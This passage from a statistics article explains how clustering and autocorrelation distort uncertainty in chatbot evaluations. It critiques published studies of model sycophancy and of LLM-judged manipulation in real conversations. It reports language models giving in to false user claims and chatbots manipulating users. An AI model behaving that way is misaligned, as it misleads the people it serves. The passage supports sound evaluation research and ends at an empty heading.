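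The pattern of dependence can matter as much as its strength. If neighbouring turns correlated at 0.3, the correlation decayed with the distance between turns as in an AR(1) model, and conversations did not otherwise differ, the design effect for 20 turns would be about 1.8. It would be 6.7 if every pair of turns within a conversation correlated at 0.3.

### Correlations between a metric and a label

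Researchers often test whether two measures move together from turn to turn, for example whether a judge is more likely to label a reply manipulative when it contains more flattering words. They are then estimating a correlation between two series, so the formula for a mean no longer applies.

Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019), in *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation*, trace the right formula to a 1935 paper by the statistician M. S. Bartlett. If the metric has lag-1 autocorrelation r₁ and the label has r₂, then:

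effective sample size for a correlation = n(1 − r₁r₂)/(1 + r₁r₂)

The product r₁ × r₂ appears because a correlation is a rescaled average. At each turn, the analyst multiplies the metric's deviation from its mean by the label's deviation from its mean, then averages these products over all turns. If the two series are unrelated, the products at neighbouring turns correlate at r₁ × r₂, so the formula for a mean applies to the series of products. When the label at each turn is independent of the label at the turn before, its deviations change sign at random, and neighbouring products are uncorrelated however strongly the metric correlates from turn to turn.

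Suppose a conversation has 200 turns, the correlation between metric and label is 0.15, and the metric's autocorrelation is 0.8. The p-values below come from the ordinary t-test for a correlation with the effective sample size in place of n, as described in *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series*.

| Label autocorrelation | Product r₁r₂ | Effective size | p-value | Size from the formula for a mean | p-value with that size |
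|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 200 | 0.03 | 22 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 86 | 0.17 | 22 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 44 | 0.33 | 22 | 0.50 |

The formula for a mean gives 22 in every row because it does not use the label. In the first row, it discards a result that the ordinary test assessed correctly. In the other two rows, the ordinary test overstates the evidence, but the formula for a mean overcorrects. This matters for published work because Schessl's checklist for turn-level correlations recommends this formula.

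The product formula also agrees with independent work in climate science. *Pitfalls of Climate Network Construction* (2022) finds that when two unrelated AR(1) series both have an autocorrelation of 0.9, the variance of their estimated correlation is 9.53 times as large as it would be without autocorrelation. The product formula gives the same number, whereas the formula for a mean gives 19.

Afyouni and colleagues used brain scans to show how many false positives the uncorrected test can produce. They correlated the activity of one region in one person's brain with that of 114 regions in another person's. Since the two people had been scanned separately, any relationship was a coincidence, and a 5% test should have flagged about six regions. The uncorrected test flagged 40. A corrected test, which uses autocorrelation at every lag as well as correlations between the two series, flagged three.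 The first person's region was strongly autocorrelated, but the correction changed almost nothing when the other region had almost no autocorrelation, as the product rule predicts.

Bartlett's formula assumes that both series follow the AR(1) pattern and that there is no true relationship between them at any lag, so it is better suited to testing whether a relationship exists than to putting a confidence interval around a strong one. Afyouni and colleagues give a more general version for other patterns, which sums the products of the two series' autocorrelations at every lag. They built their own method because even that version fails when the series are related. All these formulas treat the data as continuous series, but two hundred turns from ten separate conversations are not one series. If some conversations are high on both the metric and the label throughout, the autocorrelation within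 each conversation won't reflect that.

### The Moulton factor

Regression has a counterpart that handles clusters directly. Suppose researchers regress each turn's score on some predictor, such as the wording of the system prompt or the tone of the user's last message. Economists call the ratio between the true variance of the estimated effect and the variance from the pooled formula the Moulton factor. In the 2015 guide, Cameron and Miller give it as approximately:

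Moulton factor = 1 + (m − 1) × ρₓ × ρᵤ

Here ρᵤ is the within-cluster correlation of the errors (the parts of the scores that the predictor doesn't explain), and ρₓ is the within-cluster correlation of the predictor. When the predictor is constant within each conversation, ρₓ is 1 and the formula becomes the design effect. When the predictor is unrelated to which conversation a turn belongs to, ρₓ is 0 and the pooled standard error is about right, even if the scores are heavily clustered.

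The guide's best-known example comes from a study of the wages of 18,946 workers in 49 American states. The errors of two workers in the same state had a correlation of only 0.032, but the predictor had the same value for everyone in a state, and each state contributed 387 workers on average. The Moulton factor was 13.3, so the correct standard error was 3.7 times the one from the pooled formula.

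For the invented study, with 20 turns per conversation and an error correlation of 0.3, the formula gives these results for four kinds of predictor.

| Predictor | ρₓ | Moulton factor | False positives in a nominal 5% pooled test |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt, fixed for each conversation | 1 | 6.7 | 45% |
| Hostile user message, commoner in some conversations | 0.2 | 2.1 | 18% |
| A feature that occurs at random turns | 0 | 1 | 5% |
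| A feature present in exactly half the turns of every conversation | −0.05 | 0.7 | 2% |

In *Consequences of ignoring clustering in linear regression*, Ntani, Inskip and colleagues (2021) found the same spread in simulations. They created data sets with 100 clusters of 100 observations and no real relationship between predictor and outcome, then ran a regression that ignored the clusters. With a continuous predictor that varied mostly between clusters, the false positive rate exceeded 10% at an ICC of 0.01 and reached about 70% at 0.3. With a yes-or-no predictor, whose frequency they allowed to vary much less between clusters, the rate ranged from 2% to 13% and was lowest when the predictor was about equally common in every cluster. The formula predicts about 72% for a predictor that is constant within each cluster and 2% for one that is perfectly balanced, which closely match the highest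 and lowest rates in the simulations.

A study of chatbots should therefore report the level at which its predictor varies. Without this, readers can't tell from an ICC of 0.3 whether a pooled p-value was far too small, about right or slightly too large.

### When ignoring clusters is conservative

The analysis in the last row of the table overstates the uncertainty. This happens when researchers make comparisons within a cluster, because whatever the observations in the cluster share then cancels out. If one scenario is unusually hard, it is hard for both chatbots under test, so the difference between them is unaffected. The pooled formula still counts the variation between scenarios as noise.

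Suppose two chatbots each face the same 200 scenarios once. Chatbot A gives in to the false claim in 60 scenarios and chatbot B in 44, a difference of 8 percentage points. Both give in on the same 32 scenarios, which leaves 28 where only A gives in and 12 where only B does. Treating the 400 results as independent gives a standard error of 4.4 points, an interval from −0.6 to 16.6 points, and a p-value of 0.07, so this analysis would miss the difference. Taking the difference within each scenario gives a standard error of 3.1 points, an interval from 1.9 to 14.1 points, and a p-value of 0.01.

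If the two chatbots' scores have equal variance and correlate at ρ across scenarios, pairing multiplies the variance of the difference by 1 − ρ. Miller calls this a free reduction in variance and recommends paired comparisons wherever they are feasible. In his worked example, with a correlation of 0.5, he reports a reduction of a third, but his formula gives a half.

*Design effect in multicenter studies* (Vierron and Giraudeau, 2009) connects this case with the ordinary design effect. Their formula for comparing two groups of patients spread over several medical centres is 1 + (S − 1) × ICC, where S measures how unevenly the groups are spread. In a perfectly balanced study S is 0, which again gives 1 − ICC. Their example has 343 hypothetical patients in ten centres, an ICC of 0.10, and about a quarter of the patients in the first group.

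| Share of each centre's patients in the first group | Design effect |
|---|---|
| 20% to 29% | 0.91 |
| 7% to 63% | 1.48 |
| 0% or 100% | 4.28 |

The middle row resembles a comparison of chatbots from real-world logs, where each user talks to several chatbots but has a favourite. The bottom row resembles one where each user talks to only one chatbot. A study that gives both chatbots every scenario, as a simulated test can, has values at or below those in the top row. Hounyo (2026) makes the more general point in *When Does Heteroskedasticity Matter?* that the same dependence can raise the variance of one regression estimate and lower that of another, even in the same regression.

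This kind of caution hides real differences. *Accounting for centre-effects in multicentre trials with a binary outcome* calculates that in a trial with an 80% chance of detecting its target effect, ignoring the centres would lower that chance by 0.4 percentage points at an ICC of 0.01, 4.3 points at 0.10 and 12.1 points at 0.25. In the same way, a pooled analysis of matched scenarios makes it easier for a developer to find "no significant difference" between a new model and an older, safer one, which can be falsely reassuring.

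The protection also disappears if the effect differs between clusters. *Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect* simulated experiments in which a treatment had no effect on average but raised the outcome in some clusters and lowered it in others. Analyses that ignored this variation had false positive rates of roughly 20% to 50%, and even very small variation could produce a rate of about 20%. A model that allowed each cluster its own average but assumed the same effect everywhere did not lower these rates.

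Chatbots may well behave this way. A hostile message might make a chatbot give in more readily about medicine and less readily about history. In the invented study, suppose that half the user's messages in every conversation are hostile, and that the effect of hostility varies between conversations with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The variance factor would then rise from 0.7 to about 1.6, and the pooled test would give false positives about 12% of the time instead of 2%. A balanced design therefore does not by itself justify treating turns as independent. The analysis also has to allow the effect to vary between conversations, and only some of the standard remedies do this.

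## Which analyses give trustworthy uncertainty for grouped conversations?

Researchers usually account for clustering in one of four ways: they reduce each conversation to one number, use cluster-robust standard errors, resample whole conversations in a bootstrap, or fit a mixed-effects model. With a few hundred independent conversations of equal length, all four give nearly the same margin of error for an average. The choice matters more when lengths vary, when the effect differs between conversations, or when there are few clusters.

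### One number per conversation

The simplest method is to compute one number for each conversation, such as the share of turns in which the chatbot gives in, and to treat those numbers as the data. In the invented study of false claims, this reduces 4,000 scores to 200 shares. With an ICC of 0.3, the shares have a standard deviation of about 26.5 percentage points, so the standard error of their average is 26.5/√200, or 1.9 points, which matches the figure from the design effect. An ordinary t-test can then compare the average with the developer's 27%.

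This method estimates the mean over conversations. It assumes that conversations are independent but assumes nothing about the turns within them, so it can handle a score that drops to zero when the chatbot collapses and then stays at zero.

It also works for some predictors that change during a conversation. If half of the user's messages are hostile, the analyst can take each conversation's rate of giving in after hostile messages, subtract its rate after neutral ones, and test whether the 200 differences average zero. The test remains valid even if hostility matters more in some conversations than in others, because each conversation contributes its own difference.

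The method fails if conversations share a user or a scenario; the analyst then needs one number per user or per scenario. It is also wrong for a claim about the average reply, which needs the mean over turns. The analyst can't compute a difference for a conversation without hostile messages, and dropping such conversations may change the population that the result describes.

### Cluster-robust standard errors

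Cluster-robust methods keep every turn and the usual estimate, such as the mean over turns, and correct only the standard error. Miller brought them into language-model evaluation from the social sciences. For n scores with overall average s̄, where s_ic is score i in cluster c, the formula is:

SE_clustered = √[ SE² + (1/n²) × Σ_c Σ_i Σ_j≠i (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄) ]

SE is the ordinary standard error, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different scores in the same cluster. When two scores are both above or both below the average, the product of their deviations is positive, which increases the clustered standard error.

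The same calculation is easier by hand if you subtract the overall average from each score, add up the results within each conversation, square these totals, add the squares, take the square root and divide by n.

Model B from the earlier comparison gave in at every reply of two four-reply conversations and nowhere else, which is 8 of its 200 replies, or 4%. At that average rate, a four-reply conversation should contain 0.16 failures, so the two failed conversations are each 3.84 above the expected number. The other three short conversations are each 0.16 below it, and the five long ones are each 1.44 below theirs. The squares of these differences add up to 39.9, which gives a standard error of 3.2 percentage points. The formula for independent replies gives 1.4 points.

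This formula produced the ratios given earlier for three real tests (3.05 on DROP, 1.88 on MGSM and 1.10 on RACE-H). DROP's 9,622 questions come from only 588 passages. Miller recommends publishing the number of clusters next to the number of questions, so readers can see which one limits the precision.

These standard errors remain valid under any pattern of dependence within a cluster, including autocorrelation and effects that vary between clusters, but they require many independent clusters. They are also unreliable when one very long conversation dominates the sum of squares.

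For two models tested on the same items, Miller applies the same calculation to differences. If d_ic is model A's score minus model B's on item i in cluster c, and d̄ is the average difference, then:

SE_paired,clustered = (1/n) × √[ Σ_c Σ_i Σ_j (d_ic − d̄)(d_jc − d̄) ]

The sum over j includes i itself. If every item is its own cluster, the formula reduces to the ordinary standard error of the average difference.

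In the earlier paired example, chatbot A gave in on 8 percentage points more of the 200 scenarios than chatbot B, with a standard error of 3.1 points. Suppose the scenarios were 50 false claims in four wordings each. Pairing wouldn't make the four wordings of a claim independent. If the differences for wordings of the same claim had an ICC of 0.4, the design effect would be 2.2 and the standard error 4.6 points. The interval would then be −1.1 to 17.1 points, and the result would no longer be significant.

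Readers can also do a paired comparison from published figures if they know each model's standard error and the correlation r between the two sets of scores. The standard error of the difference is √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B). Miller asks evaluators to report r for this reason.

### Resampling whole conversations

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by building new data sets from the original one. In the clustered version, a computer draws 200 conversations at random from the study's 200, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps every turn of each conversation it draws, recalculates the result, and repeats this a few thousand times. The range spanned by the middle 95% of the results is the 95% confidence interval. Drawing turns individually would break up the conversations and repeat the error of the pooled analysis.

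The bootstrap works for almost any quantity, such as the median turn at which a chatbot collapses or the correlation between a metric and a label. Miller considers it unnecessary for a plain average from a large test and recommends it only for complicated estimates or sampling schemes. The bootstrap needs enough independent clusters to represent the population. Resampling also cannot produce outcomes that are missing from the data, so if none of the 200 conversations contains a severe failure, the interval for the rate of severe failures will have zero width.

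*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a Python package whose `cluster_ci` function resamples whole clusters. The package also corrects for multiple comparisons and runs paired tests, but these tests treat each item as independent, so someone with turn-level data should first reduce them to one row per scenario and model. Chandrahas attributes Miller's threefold increase in the standard error to repeated answers to the same question, but the increase comes from DROP, where different questions share a passage.

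### Mixed-effects models

A mixed-effects model describes the clusters explicitly. For a yes-or-no score, it usually works with the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of giving in divided by the probability of holding firm. A simple version for the effect of a hostile message is:

log-odds of giving in = b₀ + b₁ × hostile + u_c

The term u_c, called a random intercept, makes conversation c more or less prone to giving in than average. The software models these terms with a bell-shaped distribution and estimates its spread. The exponential of b₁ is an odds ratio, so a value of 2 means that hostility doubles the odds of giving in within a given conversation.

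Such a model can include scenarios, users and conversations together and estimate how much each contributes to the variation. However, it requires more assumptions, and the random intercept only allows conversations to differ in their baseline. In the formula above, hostility still has the same effect in every conversation.

In the earlier example of 200 conversations, hostility had no effect on average, but its effect varied between conversations with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The correct standard error there is about 1.8 points. A linear model with only a random intercept would give about 1.2 and produce false positives roughly 20% of the time, compared with 12% for the pooled test. Adding a random slope fixes this by letting the effect of hostility differ between conversations. The other three methods allow for this variation automatically.

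Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) argue for wider use of mixed models in AI evaluation in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They used mixed models to analyse 22 language models on three tests. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in a test, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on the wider set of similar questions. Some pairs of language models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

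The right standard error also depends on this distinction. The ordinary formula is valid for a claim about similar questions if the questions are independent, but it gives too wide an interval for a claim about a fixed set, because it includes uncertainty about which questions the test happened to contain. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, mixed models gave similar estimates of generalised accuracy to the other methods, with the narrowest intervals. NIST attributes the narrower intervals to additional assumptions, so they are useful only if those assumptions roughly hold.

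Mixed models can also reveal differences that an average doesn't show. In NIST's data, the language models scored about 83% on both of two reasoning tasks. On the task about small tables of data, their accuracy varied more from question to question, but they answered each question consistently. They were less consistent on any given question in the other task, which asks whether arguments are valid. Similarly, a chatbot that gives in 30% of the time could do so reliably in a few situations or unpredictably in all of them, and developers would respond differently to each pattern.

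### Choosing the cluster

All four methods depend on choosing the right cluster. A good rule is to use the highest level at which the researchers sampled cases or assigned treatments.

| Design | Cluster |
|---|---|
| 200 false claims, one simulated conversation about each | Conversation, which is also the claim |
| 200 false claims, five runs of each | Claim |
| 50 false claims in four wordings each | Original claim |
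| Logs in which people hold many conversations | User |
| Trial that assigns people to a warm or a neutral chatbot | Participant |
| Trial that assigns whole school classes | Class |

Clustering at a higher level also accounts for similarity at the levels nested within it. For example, an analysis clustered by participant accounts for similarity among one person's conversations and among the turns within each, so it needs no separate correction for turns.

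In trials with human participants, the cluster is usually the participant, even if each person has dozens of conversations. In *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) recommend matching the unit of randomisation to the groups within which participants can affect one another. For example, if classmates show each other their chatbot's answers, researchers should randomise whole classes, and the class becomes the cluster.

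Test problems built from different templates can still share a source, and so belong to the same cluster. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) used GSM-Symbolic, a mathematics test whose 250 templates each produce many versions of a problem but come from only 100 original questions. Qiu first divided the data by template within each difficulty level, found that many of the original questions had ended up in both parts, and divided the data again by original question. Sycophancy scenarios that a language model has rewritten from a smaller set also need to be grouped by original scenario.

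A shared label does not always make a cluster, though. Qiu grouped the problems in another mathematics test, MATH-500, into 35 combinations of subject and difficulty. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 58% of the time when each simulated evaluation took all its problems from 12 of these groups, but 99% of the time when every evaluation used the same mix of groups. Similarly, if a chatbot test always has 50 medical and 50 legal scenarios, the topics are a fixed part of the design, and the scenarios are the clusters.

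### When there are few clusters

Clustering at a higher level leaves fewer clusters, which can make the analysis fail in a different way. Qiu measured how serious this failure is by repeatedly drawing 100 GSM-Symbolic problems from a larger pool whose overall score was known. The table shows how often two kinds of nominal 95% interval contained that score.

| Templates | Problems from each | Ordinary interval | Cluster bootstrap |
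|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 | 2 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 | 5 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 | 10 | 51% | 85% |

The cluster bootstrap was much better than ignoring the templates, but with ten templates its intervals still missed the true value too often. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming tasks from 12 software projects, Qiu drew 40 tasks at a time. The cluster bootstrap's intervals contained the full-test score 91% of the time when the tasks came from eight projects, 82% with four, 53% with two and never with one.

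The last result occurs because, with a single cluster, the deviations from the average add up to zero by definition, so Miller's formula gives a standard error of zero. The bootstrap draws the same cluster every time, so its interval has no width. The ordinary interval, which ignores projects, still contained the score 83% of the time. A clustered analysis can therefore be worse than a pooled one when there are almost no clusters.

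Several corrections help when there are few clusters. The simplest is to replace the multiplier 1.96 with the value from a t-distribution whose degrees of freedom equal the number of clusters minus one, which is 2.26 for ten clusters and 2.78 for five. Other options are CR2, an adjusted standard error, and the wild cluster bootstrap, which typically creates artificial data sets by randomly flipping the signs of whole clusters' deviations. Qiu points out that these methods still depend on the clusters in the sample, so with only two or three clusters they cannot recover variation missing from the sample.

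Qiu estimated the ICC from other data and widened the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. For the plain success rate, this brought the coverage of the concentrated samples to 93% to 98% on GSM-Symbolic and 94% to 95% on SWE-bench. Coverage was lower for the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, at 85% with 20 templates and 76% with ten. Chatbot studies that report whether any of several runs failed use a similar measure, so the correction may not work as well for them.

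Small samples can make intervals unreliable even without clusters. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object to intervals based on the central limit theorem, the result that averages of many independent observations follow a bell-shaped curve. Miller's intervals rely on this theorem. In simulations with 100 independent questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and less often in smaller tests. When a model gets every question right or every question wrong, the standard error is zero and the interval has no width, as if the true rate were known exactly.

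The usual formula can also give impossible values. Model B failed in two of its ten conversations, or 20%, and the formula gives an interval from −5% to 45%. The Wilson interval, a method for proportions that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, is 6% to 51%. It applies here because each conversation contributes one yes-or-no result. It would not be valid for the 200 replies, because it also assumes independence.

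Bowyer and colleagues then simulated clustered questions. With small samples, neither ordinary nor cluster-robust intervals reached their stated coverage, but intervals from a Bayesian model did. The model starts with a spread of plausible rates and plausible differences between clusters, then updates both with the data. The comparison gave the Bayesian method an advantage, because the simulations drew the true rates from the same distribution that the method assumed. But when they changed that distribution, the Bayesian intervals' coverage generally remained at least as good as that of the standard intervals.

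They accept that the standard intervals work for large tests but deliberately give no exact cut-off. The three tests on which Miller reported clustered standard errors all have at least 250 clusters, so the disagreement is mainly about small tests. Chatbot researchers should judge a test's size by its number of clusters, which makes a study with 4,000 turns from 20 conversations small.

### Crossed sources in two sycophancy studies

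When researchers test every model on the same scenarios, the scores are grouped by both scenario and model. Statisticians call these groupings crossed because neither is nested within the other. If the claim is only about the models tested, the analyst can treat the models as fixed and cluster by scenario. If the claim is about language models in general, the models are also a sample, and the number of models limits the precision of the estimate.

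Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, took the first approach. They asked five models questions about images, such as clock faces and pathology slides, and had a user assert a wrong answer. The user applied one of five kinds of pressure, from a flat statement to a claim of authority, either with the question or after the model had answered. The study produced 13,548 observations from only 388 questions. They fitted a logistic mixed model with a random intercept for each question and fixed effects for the five models.

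On the log-odds scale, questions accounted for 46.4% of the variation in whether the final answer was sycophantic, after allowing for the fixed effects. This share is the intraclass correlation (ICC), calculated as the variance of the random intercepts (2.853) divided by that variance plus 3.29, a constant for logistic models. The design effect formula needs the ICC of the yes-or-no scores themselves, so this figure shouldn't be used in it directly. For a behaviour that occurs half the time, it corresponds to an ICC of roughly 0.33 on the yes-or-no scale. Even at that level, a pooled analysis would have been badly wrong for many comparisons.

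The statistical model's odds ratios can also be mistaken for ratios of rates. When the pressure came with the question, a flat statement had an odds ratio of 14.6 for sycophancy in the models' reasoning, compared with an expression of strong conviction. That figure compares the two kinds of pressure for the same question and model. Averaged over all questions and models, the rates were 57% and 25%, so the behaviour was 2.3 times as common with a flat statement, and the odds ratio between these averages is about 4.

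Islam and colleagues gave the effect of pressure no random slope, so their model assumes that each kind of pressure shifts every question's log-odds by the same amount. This assumption may make the model's p-values too small. It doesn't affect the intervals for their rates, which they calculated separately by resampling whole questions 2,000 times. One model, Mistral-Small-4, had only one usable clock question, and they rightly gave no interval for it.

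The design was not fully crossed, because for each model the study kept only the questions that model had answered correctly without pressure. This left 214 to 308 questions per model, so some differences between models could have come from the questions. When the comparison was repeated on 126 questions that all five models had answered correctly, the rates fell but the ranking hardly changed, which supports the study's ranking of these five models.

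*Why LLMs Give In*, the medical study with 1.2 million trials, took the second approach. It tested five models on 500 questions under 48 conditions, with ten runs of each, and fitted random intercepts for both questions and models. The large number of trials made the confidence intervals very narrow. For example, when a user disputed a correct answer, citing one fabricated source multiplied the odds of sycophancy by 0.63, with an interval of 0.61 to 0.65.

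However, sycophancy fell with the fabricated source in only four of the five models. In Qwen2.5-72B, it rose from 7.9% to 12.6%. The odds ratios calculated from the published rates range from 0.28 to 1.67 across the models. Treating the logarithms of these ratios as five observations from a wider population of models gives an average odds ratio of about 0.62, close to the published one, but a 95% interval of roughly 0.25 to 1.5. These data therefore do not establish whether a fabricated source would lower or raise sycophancy in language models on average, and more trials with the same five models would not settle the question. The published interval is much narrower because the analysis had no random slopes and so assumed that the source had the same effect on every model.

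The same limit applies to the study's claim that sycophancy varies more between questions than between models. When the user disputed an earlier answer, the random intercepts had standard deviations of about 2.8 for questions and 1.7 for models on the log-odds scale. With five models, a 95% interval for a standard deviation runs from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, so the figure for models could be anywhere from 1 to 5. The claim is safer when the false statement came with the question, because the estimates were 4.2 for questions and 1.2 for models, and the upper limit for models is 3.3, still below the estimate for questions.

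Even these wider intervals are valid only if the five models are independent draws from a defined population. The researchers chose open-weight models, two of them from the Qwen family, and related models may share weaknesses. Results like these are best reported separately for each named model, with uncertainty calculated across the 500 questions. A claim about models in general would need many more models, chosen from a stated population, and an analysis that lets the effect differ between them.

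## What did the study of 202 conversations find, and does its 42% figure hold up?

Schessl's April 2026 paper analysed 202 real conversations twice, first treating every turn as independent and then allowing for clustering within conversations. Of the 81 associations that were significant in the first, pooled analysis, 34 (42%) were not significant in the second. The paper's subtitle says that 42% of turn-level findings in research of this kind "may be spurious". The count describes this data set fairly, but it doesn't show that 42% of findings are false, in this data set or in other studies.

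### The conversations and their labels

Five German-speaking users supplied 202 conversations with ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Claude. The conversations contained 11,639 turn pairs in total, and a typical conversation had about 36 pairs. Some conversations dealt with everyday topics such as cooking and travel, and others had turned adversarial during long use.

The study looked for measurable text features that correlate with manipulation by the chatbot. An LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.6, gave every turn pair three yes-or-no labels. The main label, "malicious", marks replies that manipulate the user, for example by quietly redefining a concept or wearing down a boundary in small steps. The other two mark the redefinition of established terms and what the paper calls "emergent co-construction". The judge read each whole conversation, then labelled it in overlapping chunks of 30 turns.

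When the judge labelled the conversations again with different chunk boundaries, the two sets of "malicious" labels had a kappa of 0.82, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This shows that the labels were consistent, but it doesn't show that they were accurate. A computational linguist reviewed a sample and found no systematic errors, but nobody labelled the conversations independently of the judge.

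Schessl then computed 66 metrics for each turn pair. One group, embedding velocity, represents each message's meaning as a list of numbers and measures how far those numbers move from one turn to the next. Other metrics are running totals or averages over the last 20 turns. Across ten representative families of metrics, the average lag-1 autocorrelation ranged from 0.06 for embedding velocity to 0.93 for running totals.

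### From 81 associations to 47

The 66 metrics and three labels give 198 possible associations. The first stage of Schessl's procedure computes the correlation between each metric and each label over all turn pairs, treating the pairs as independent. It then applies the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which adjusts the cut-off for the number of tests so that, if the p-values are valid, false findings make up at most about 5% of those accepted. This stage accepted 81 associations.

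The second stage retests each of the 81 associations in two ways. One test replaces the sample size of 11,639 with the effective sample size for a mean, which is calculated from the metric's average autocorrelation and is never set below the number of conversations. For running totals, the effective sample size is about 435. The other test is a cluster bootstrap that resamples whole conversations 2,000 times. An association survives only if both p-values are below 0.05.

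Of the 81 associations, 47 survived: 27 of the 44 involving the "malicious" label and 20 of the 37 involving the other two. Schessl uses the term "inflation rate" for the share that did not survive.

The procedure's second stage does not adjust for the number of tests. The first stage does, but it uses the pooled p-values that the paper considers unreliable. If none of the 198 associations were real and the corrected test worked as intended, up to about ten could still pass both stages. Applying the Benjamini–Hochberg method to the corrected p-values of all 198 would fix this and make the pooled stage unnecessary.

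Some of the published figures also don't fit the procedure. For a timestamp metric with an autocorrelation of 0.70, the paper gives an effective sample size of 779, but the formula gives 2,054. For an interaction term with an autocorrelation of 0.50, it gives 1,317 instead of 3,880. These metrics may have covered fewer turns, but the paper doesn't say so. The timestamp metric's pooled p-value of 0.041 is too high to have passed the first stage, where the cut-off for 81 findings from 198 tests would be about 0.02, or at most 0.033 if Schessl had screened each label separately. Outside researchers can't easily resolve these discrepancies, because the conversations are private and the results table identifies metrics only by codes.

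### What the held-out conversations showed

Schessl set aside 50 of the 202 conversations, with 2,871 turn pairs, and explored the other 152. Before the judge labelled the 50, Schessl filed a plan with six hypotheses, each predicting the direction of an association. The plan was an internal document, available on request, so there is no public record of its date or contents.

Five of the six associations went in the predicted direction, and three were significant after correction. This is the paper's best evidence that some of the metrics are associated with the labels, since chance alone would rarely produce three significant results out of six.

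The better-known result comes from the 74 associations that passed the pooled test in the 152 exploratory conversations. An association counted as replicated if it had the same direction and was significant after correction in the 50 new conversations.

| Result in the 152 exploratory conversations | Associations | Replicated in the other 50 | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant before and after correction | 44 | 25 | 57% |
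| Significant only before correction | 30 | 9 | 30% |

Schessl concludes that the correction predicts which findings will generalise. An ordinary test comparing the two rates appears to support this, with a p-value of about 0.02, but it treats the 74 associations as independent. They all come from the same conversations, and many involve variants of one metric or the same metric with different labels. If one version of a metric replicates, a smoothed version probably will too. The comparison therefore has the same flaw as a pooled analysis of turns, except that it treats metrics as independent instead of turns. If this dependence made the true variance only 1.35 times what the test assumes, the p-value would rise to 0.05.

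A more basic problem is that almost any stricter test would have produced a similar pattern, because associations that survive correction tend to be stronger, and strong associations replicate more often. To show that correcting for clustering helps in particular, the paper would need to compare the 44 associations that survived with the 44 that had the smallest pooled p-values. If the second group replicated just as often, lowering the p-value cut-off would have worked as well.

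The replication rates may also be low for reasons unrelated to the correction. The judge labelled 29% of turns as malicious in the exploratory conversations but only 9% in the held-out ones, where the typical association was also 23% weaker. With fewer conversations and fewer positive labels, the held-out test would have missed some real associations.

### Why failing the correction does not make a finding false

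A corrected p-value of 0.08 means that the data are weaker evidence than they first seemed, but it doesn't show that the association is absent. In the invented study of false claims, testing the chatbot's rate against the developer's 27% gave a corrected p-value of about 0.10, but the true rate could still have been 30%.

The replication results suggest that many of the uncorrected findings were real. Without a true association, a result would be significant in the original direction only about 2.5% of the time, so fewer than one of the 30 pooled-only findings would be expected to replicate, but nine (30%) did. The associations overlap, so some of the nine may have replicated together by luck, but this many replications would still be unlikely if all 30 findings were false.

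How many of the 30 were real depends on how often the held-out test would detect a real association. About half would be real if it did so 60% of the time, and about three quarters if it did so only 40% of the time. The lower rate is more plausible for the pooled-only associations because they were probably weaker than the others. Some of the 44 that passed the correction may also have been false. So 42% is not an estimate of the share of false findings, even for this data set.

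Schessl also reports a comparison with chance that is less convincing than it looks. Tests within single conversations found 1,408 significant associations, compared with an average of 540 when the labels in each conversation were randomly shuffled. But shuffling breaks up runs of consecutive turns with the same label. A metric and a label that both change slowly will often line up by accident, and shuffled labels won't reproduce those matches. Shifting the whole sequence of labels by a random number of turns would have kept the runs intact and given a fairer baseline.

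### Does autocorrelation predict which findings fail?

The paper attributes the losses to autocorrelation, which it calls the best single predictor of whether a finding will replicate. It reports that three families of metrics whose values depend little on earlier turns lost 14% of their findings, while seven families with stronger dependence lost 33%. This comparison omits two of the twelve families, both of which had low autocorrelation and lost a large share of their findings. The full results for the "malicious" label show no clear trend.

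| Family of metrics | Average autocorrelation | Significant when pooled | Lost after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding velocity | 0.06 | 3 | 1 |
| Compression-based | 0.11 | 2 | 2 |
| Differences between turns | 0.20 | 3 | 0 |
| Derived features | 0.20 | 11 | 6 |
| Directional | 0.21 | 1 | 0 |
| Thermodynamic cycle | 0.35 | 4 | 2 |
| Frame distance | 0.45 | 3 | 1 |
| Lexical and structural | 0.50 | 9 | 3 |
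| Interaction terms | 0.50 | 2 | 1 |
| Timestamps | 0.70 | 1 | 0 |
| Rolling windows | 0.91 | 3 | 0 |
| Running totals | 0.93 | 2 | 1 |

The five families with an autocorrelation of 0.21 or less lost 9 of 20 findings (45%). The other seven lost 8 of 24 (33%). These counts are too small to show that low autocorrelation increases the share of findings lost, but they don't support the paper's statement that autocorrelation "fully predicted" the inflation rate.

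The table suggests what caused many of the losses. At an autocorrelation of 0.11, the effective sample size formula widens the standard error by only about 12%, so this correction can overturn only results already close to the cut-off. The failures among compression-based metrics and derived features therefore probably came from the bootstrap, which also accounts for differences between conversations. A few conversations might combine unusual values of a metric with many manipulative replies, or the association might be positive in some conversations and negative in others. Neither pattern would necessarily show up in the correlation between neighbouring turns. The paper doesn't report how many associations failed each test, or any intraclass correlations, which would help settle the question.

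If this explanation is right, the paper's remedy, clustering by conversation, is better than its diagnosis.

### The wrong formula for a correlation

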